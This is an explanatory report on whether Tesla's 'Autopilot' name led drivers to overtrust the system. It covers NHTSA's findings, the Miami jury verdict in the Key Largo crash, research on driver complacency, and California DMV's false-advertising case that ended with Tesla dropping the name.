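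Near the end of the document, the agency wrote that the name "Autopilot" doesn't imply a Level 2 feature and instead "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control". It said the word may lead drivers to think the automation is more capable than it is and to trust it too much. Other carmakers generally used more conservative words, such as "assist", "sense" or "team".

Buttigieg had kept his remark separate from this investigation, but by the time it closed, his own agency had included naming in its comparisons and had linked the name to overreliance (trusting a system to do more than it can, and so paying too little attention). Christopher Hart had already worried in 2017 that drivers might conclude from the name that they "need not pay any attention to the driving task". Hart was a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but doesn't regulate cars.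 Singer and Jenness quote his comment.

NHTSA wrote only that the name "may" have this effect, and gave no figures for it. Comparing Autopilot with other makers' systems couldn't isolate the effect, because the systems differed in more than name. The agency also couldn't simply compare crash rates, since Teslas report some crashes automatically, while most of the other makers depended on customers to report them. NHTSA based its finding of a defect on Autopilot's weak controls, and that finding didn't depend on what it wrote about the name.

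On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a "recall query" (RQ24009) into whether the software update had worked. It doesn't appear to have published an outcome. The result would have been useful for judging the effect of the name as well as for safety, because the update changed the warnings but not the name. If drivers had become much more attentive afterwards, that would have been good evidence that the warnings mattered a great deal whatever the system was called.

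### One crash in front of a jury

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him. McGee later testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

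In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and assigned most of the fault to the driver. Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told jurors in his closing argument that Tesla's decision to use the term "Autopilot" at all showed its willingness to mislead people, as Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports.

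Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict, arguing in part that the jury should not have heard so much about Musk's claims for Autopilot (Electrek, 2026). She refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Those states' attorneys general filed a brief on 9 July asking the court to reverse the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

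McGee's testimony is a very clear account of overreliance. But he said he trusted the technology, and that trust may have come from Musk's promises or his own experience of the car as well as from the name. Jurors also heard about the car's design. A business coalition supporting Tesla's appeal is asking the court to reject what it sees as a new duty to fit non-standard safety features, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The 33% covers Tesla's whole share of the fault, and nobody asked the jury how much of it was due to the name.

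No one can know whether McGee would still have reached for his dropped phone if the system in the same car had been called "DriveAssist." People reach for dropped phones in ordinary cars too. A different name might have made him more careful, or he might have bent down anyway because the car had always kept to its lane.

### A system that usually works

The main objection to blaming the name is that drivers may lose attention because watching a machine that rarely needs help is tedious, and people are bad at it. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* traces this concern to classic human factors research, which found that long periods of passive monitoring make people less vigilant. The same paper points to reliability as a key source of trust. If the car doesn't properly check whether the driver is paying attention, an inattentive driver can carry on.

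Drivers' own accounts fit this. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports interviews with FSD users, many of whom said they had grown comfortable gradually as the system kept behaving consistently. One believed it had saved them by swerving away from a car that ran a red light. Another felt nervous going back to manual driving. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Autopilot users described relying on the system when they were tired or distracted, and one found it handy after "a few too many drinks". These drivers talked about what the car could do for them and could explain why they relaxed without appealing to a misleading name, though interviews can't rule out an influence that people don't notice.

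Better evidence comes from a system with a modest name, Volvo's Pilot Assist. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, describe an earlier trial in which volunteers drove a Volvo with this Level 2 system for four weeks. Later in the trial, drivers were more likely to take their eyes or hands off the task when using the system than when driving manually. The word "Assist" evidently didn't prevent this.

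Something similar happened within half an hour in the AAA Foundation's Cadillac. Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group about all eight collision scenarios. Afterwards it was clearly more confident about only three, because the DriveAssist group had become more confident while the AutonoDrive group's answers had hardly changed. After one uneventful trip, the share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly believed that the car would slow itself for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%.

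The objection is strong, and it probably explains more of the inattention than the name does, but the name could still contribute. It could matter most at the beginning, when a driver knows little else about the system. Because the system usually works, drivers then have few chances to discover that they were wrong. Singer and Jenness noticed that their participants rarely met a situation that could have tested their beliefs. For example, a driver who starts out thinking that Autopilot will stop for a parked fire engine may go years without approaching one.

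## What did California do about the name, and how did it end?

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) got Tesla to stop marketing its driver-assistance system as Autopilot by threatening the licenses the company needs to make and sell cars in the state. The case was separate from Buttigieg's remarks. The DMV opened its inquiry in May 2021 and filed charges in July 2022, almost eight months before he first objected to the name.

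Buttigieg's department could act on a defective car but not on a misleading name. California's DMV could act on the name because it licenses car makers and dealers, and state law bars license holders from advertising misleadingly.

### The rules and the licenses

In California, an agency that wants to discipline a license holder files an "accusation", a formal document setting out the violations. California DMV's *Accusation* (2022) against Tesla's dealer license cites three rules:

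- Under section 11713(a) of the Vehicle Code, license holders may not make untrue or misleading statements in advertising.
- Under section 260.00 of title 13 of the state's regulations, advertised statements must have a basis in fact.
- Under section 1770(a)(5) of the Civil Code, a general consumer law, it is deceptive to claim that a product has qualities it lacks.

A dealer that breaks these rules can lose its license, temporarily or for good, under section 11705 of the Vehicle Code.

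None of the three is specific to automated driving. While the case was under way, the legislature filled that gap with section 24011.5 of the Vehicle Code, which bars manufacturers and dealers from naming or describing a partial-automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. The DMV later added this section to its charges.

California also had an older rule, section 228.28 of title 13, against advertising a car as autonomous when it isn't. The state counts only SAE Levels 3 to 5 as autonomous, so Level 2 systems don't qualify. Tesla's answer to the charges doesn't list this rule among those the DMV accused the company of breaking, though Tesla used the rule's history in its defence.

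To win under any of these provisions, the DMV had to show that the advertising was misleading. It didn't have to show that the car was defective or that anyone had driven badly because of the name.

The threat to Tesla was serious. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*, a Bloomberg report from December 2025, put Tesla's new registrations in California at more than 135,000 for the first nine months of that year, or roughly 15,000 a month. That was about 11% of its worldwide deliveries. Losing the manufacturing license would also have stopped Tesla's factory near San Francisco, which can build more than 650,000 cars a year.

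### From the first complaint to the hearing

The DMV took a long time to act. On 30 May 2018, a week after complaining to the Federal Trade Commission, two consumer groups sent it the Center for Auto Safety's letter *Request for Investigation of Illegal, Misleading and Dangerous Statements* (2018). They called the name "deceptive and misleading in and of itself", because it makes Americans think of airliners.

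The groups also argued, with weaker evidence, that Tesla's marketing made people drive less carefully. They described several crashes, and videos in which owners called their cars self-driving. To show that Tesla knew its customers misunderstood Autopilot, they quoted Musk telling analysts that the issue was "more one of complacency, like we get used to it". But people can get used to a system that usually works whatever its name is, so Musk's remark is at least as good an argument that familiarity, rather than marketing, made drivers less careful.

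A year later, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2019) wrote again to complain that neither the commission nor the DMV had acted. The DMV announced an inquiry in May 2021. After another year without visible results, The Star's *The California Department of Motor Vehicles said it would investigate Tesla* (2022) described the progress in its headline as "crickets".

The DMV filed two accusations on 28 July 2022, one against each license. In the dealer accusation, it objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on Tesla's website. It also objected to Tesla's statement there that it had designed the system to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", and to its description of a car that would check its owner's calendar, drive to the next appointment and then park itself. The DMV cited five dates between May 2021 and July 2022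 on which Tesla had advertised this way.

California's DMV began its case before Buttigieg spoke. Its later press releases date the accusations to November 2023, but those were amended versions. In its formal reply of 5 December 2023, titled an answer to the "First Amended Accusation", Tesla (2023) referred to "the original Accusation in July 2022". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, the DMV spent the year after its first filing researching the case.

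Tesla denied every charge and asked for a hearing, then tried to have the case dismissed without one. It argued that its website told buyers to supervise the car, and that "capability" referred to what the cars could do after future software updates. On 10 June 2024, Juliet Cox, the administrative law judge (who hears an agency's case and proposes a decision), refused to dismiss the case. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) quotes her reason, that Tesla hadn't shown that the DMV "necessarily will be unable to present any relevant evidence". She did not yet rule on whether the names misled anyone.

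The hearing ran from 21 to 25 July 2025. Electrek (2025) named two witnesses for the DMV. Melanie Rosario, a DMV officer, was to testify about the agency's investigation. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who sits on SAE's committee on automated driving, was to explain the terms used for driving automation.

### What the judge found about each name

Cox issued her proposed decision on 20 November 2025, and the DMV adopted her findings on 16 December. She found both names misleading, but for different reasons.

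She found "Autopilot" ambiguous rather than "unambiguously false", according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. She placed the name in "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguous words to mislead customers while keeping some deniability about their meaning. A reasonable person could wrongly believe that a car on Autopilot doesn't need the driver's constant, undivided attention.

On this reasoning, Musk's comparison with aircraft doesn't justify the name. A company that meant to mislead people and deny it later would want a word with one accurate meaning and one flattering meaning. That seems right, though it would cover many product names if courts applied it widely. It probably mattered that Tesla was using "Autopilot" on a website where it also promised trips with no action from the driver.

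Cox was harsher about "Full Self-Driving Capability", which she called "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Daily Dot quotes her finding that a reasonable consumer would probably think a car with this feature could travel safely without constant attention from a human. Tesla argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally. It also said the sentence about trips with no action required described the future, but Cox pointed out that it was written in the present tense.

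Tesla had already changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" during the case. The DMV accepted that change and demanded further action only on "Autopilot". Tesla therefore had to drop the name that Cox had found merely ambiguous, but it still uses most of the one she had found plainly false, with "(Supervised)" added. It isn't obvious that "Autopilot (Supervised)" would have been any worse.

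Cox proposed suspending both of Tesla's licenses for 30 days. Tesla called this "draconian", but she saw no reason to expect the company to stop without such a penalty. She rejected restitution because nobody had established how much money buyers had lost.

California agencies can adopt, change or reject a judge's proposal, and the DMV softened this one. According to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (California DMV, 2025), the DMV permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing license, so the factory was no longer at risk. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before a 30-day suspension of its dealer license began. (Bloomberg reported 90 days, but the 14 February deadline that Electrek later gave fits the DMV's 60.) Steve Gordon, the agency's director, told reporters that he was asking Tesla "to properly brand these vehicles".

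### Tesla's defences

Tesla's most distinctive argument was that the DMV had known about the names for years. Tesla had used "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016, and it said the DMV had investigated its advertising in 2014 and twice more in 2017 without objecting. Tesla invoked estoppel, under which someone who leads others to rely on a position can lose the right to reverse it, and laches, under which someone who waits too long to complain can lose the right to do so.

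The best evidence for this defence was the history of section 228.28. In a 2016 draft, the DMV listed "self-driving", "automated" and "auto-pilot" as terms that would count as advertising a car as autonomous if they were likely to make a reasonable person believe it was. The DMV removed the list from the final rule, and Tesla took the removal as implicit approval.

That inference is too strong, because a regulator can decide against listing particular words and still object when a company uses one of them misleadingly. The DMV had also charged Tesla over advertisements from 2021 and 2022, which contained much more than the two names. Still, Tesla's complaint about the delay was fair, and the consumer groups had made the same one in 2019. If the name was unlawful in 2022, it was presumably also unlawful in 2014, and the DMV could have said so.

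Tesla also claimed that the First Amendment protected its advertising. The US Constitution gives companies no right to mislead customers, so Tesla described its own speech as "truthful and nonmisleading". For most of the charges, the free-speech defence therefore depended on whether the names were misleading, which the judge was already deciding. Once she found that they were, the defence had little basis. Tesla challenged section 24011.5 more broadly, arguing that the whole section was invalid because it would also restrict honest advertising by others. A state agency in California can't strike down a statute on such grounds, so Tesla may have raised the point mainly to have it available in court.

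Tesla also argued that the Constitution required a jury to hear a case like this. Its lawyers were still making this argument during the hearing, according to Daily Journal's *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025), but the hearing went ahead without a jury.

Tesla's disclaimers about supervision were a more substantial defence. The DMV had answered this in its 2022 accusation, writing that the disclaimer "contradicts the original untrue or misleading labels and claims" and so could not cure the violation. Buttigieg had a similar complaint about the fine print. Munich's higher regional court had taken the opposite view in 2021. The two decisions don't strictly conflict, because the laws and web pages were different, but they show that sensible judges can disagree about how far a warning can correct a misleading claim.

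In a statement after the decision, quoted by Transport Topics, Tesla also objected that "not one single customer" had reported a problem. It later complained that the agency had "relied almost entirely on the testimony of a single law professor".

WardsAuto reported that the DMV gave the judge user complaints along with examples from Tesla's website, emails and social media. More importantly, Cox asked what a reasonable consumer would be likely to believe, and a judge can answer that from the advertisements. Still, a good survey would have been the best evidence of what people believed. A judge can only estimate that, and testimony from a few confused owners wouldn't have been much better, since any large company has some confused customers.

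Tesla presented a survey through a polling expert, but it seems to have backfired. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, the names had left roughly a third of the buyers polled at least partly confused about what the systems could do. That is far more confusion than in the survey of Tesla drivers the company had cited in Munich.

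The figure of a third needs some caution. Electrek's article is very critical of Tesla and doesn't give the poll's questions or the number of people polled. It also combines the two names, so the confusion might come mostly from "Full Self-Driving". The article mentions no comparison group either. If a fifth of people were just as confused about a system called "Lane Assist", the names would account for much less than a third. Still, Tesla commissioned the poll for its own defence, so the company is unlikely to have designed it to find confusion.

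All of this evidence was about what people believe. When the California DMV announced the outcome in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), it said that companies making false claims about their vehicles "endanger lives". That may be true, but the DMV hadn't needed to prove it, and none of Cox's reported findings was that the name had made anyone drive less attentively.

### The end of Autopilot, and Tesla's lawsuit

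In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* describes the change as a rebranding to "Traffic Aware Cruise Control". Tesla already used that name for the part of Autopilot that keeps a distance from the car ahead but doesn't steer. Buyers who also wanted automatic steering now had to pay for FSD.

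Tesla did more than the DMV had asked. The agency wanted the word out of Tesla's marketing in California. Tesla could have kept the system under a plainer name, but it withdrew the product from two countries. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* (2026) suggests a commercial motive. On 14 February, the day of the DMV's deadline, Tesla also stopped selling FSD for a single payment of $8,000 and offered it only by subscription, at $99 a month. Removing the free alternative would help sell subscriptions. The order and the business plan probably both influenced the decision, but nobody outside Tesla can say how much each mattered.

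New buyers got different features as well as a different name, so researchers can't use the change to measure how the name alone affected drivers' attention.

On 17 February the DMV confirmed that Tesla had complied and would keep both licenses. Tesla had already asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court, in a complaint dated 13 February, to overturn the DMV's order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* gives the case number as 26STCP00629.

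Tesla repeated its main arguments there. It said that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they didn't make the car autonomous, and that the DMV had never proved that anyone was actually confused. It also wants to regain the right to use both names. Obeying the order to avoid a suspension is consistent with contesting the finding behind it, though Electrek found it odd that Tesla sued after complying. Tesla has good reason to want the finding gone, because plaintiffs can cite it in lawsuits over crashes or the price of FSD. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet, so the finding stands for now.

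On 16 October 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out an order that had let thousands of Californians sue Tesla together over its claim that their cars had the hardware for full self-driving. The judges said there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not decide whether the claim was false, and the lawsuit continues.

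Buyers who want to sue as a group have to show that they all saw the same statement. The California DMV did not have to show this because it licenses car dealers and can object to the statement itself. This is a large part of why the DMV got Tesla to change its marketing when customers' lawsuits had not.

Tesla also changed its other contested name in Europe that month. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had begun calling FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites while it sought approval for the system there. Dutch regulators had approved a more restricted version in April and stressed that a car with it "is not self-driving". Tesla kept the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American website.
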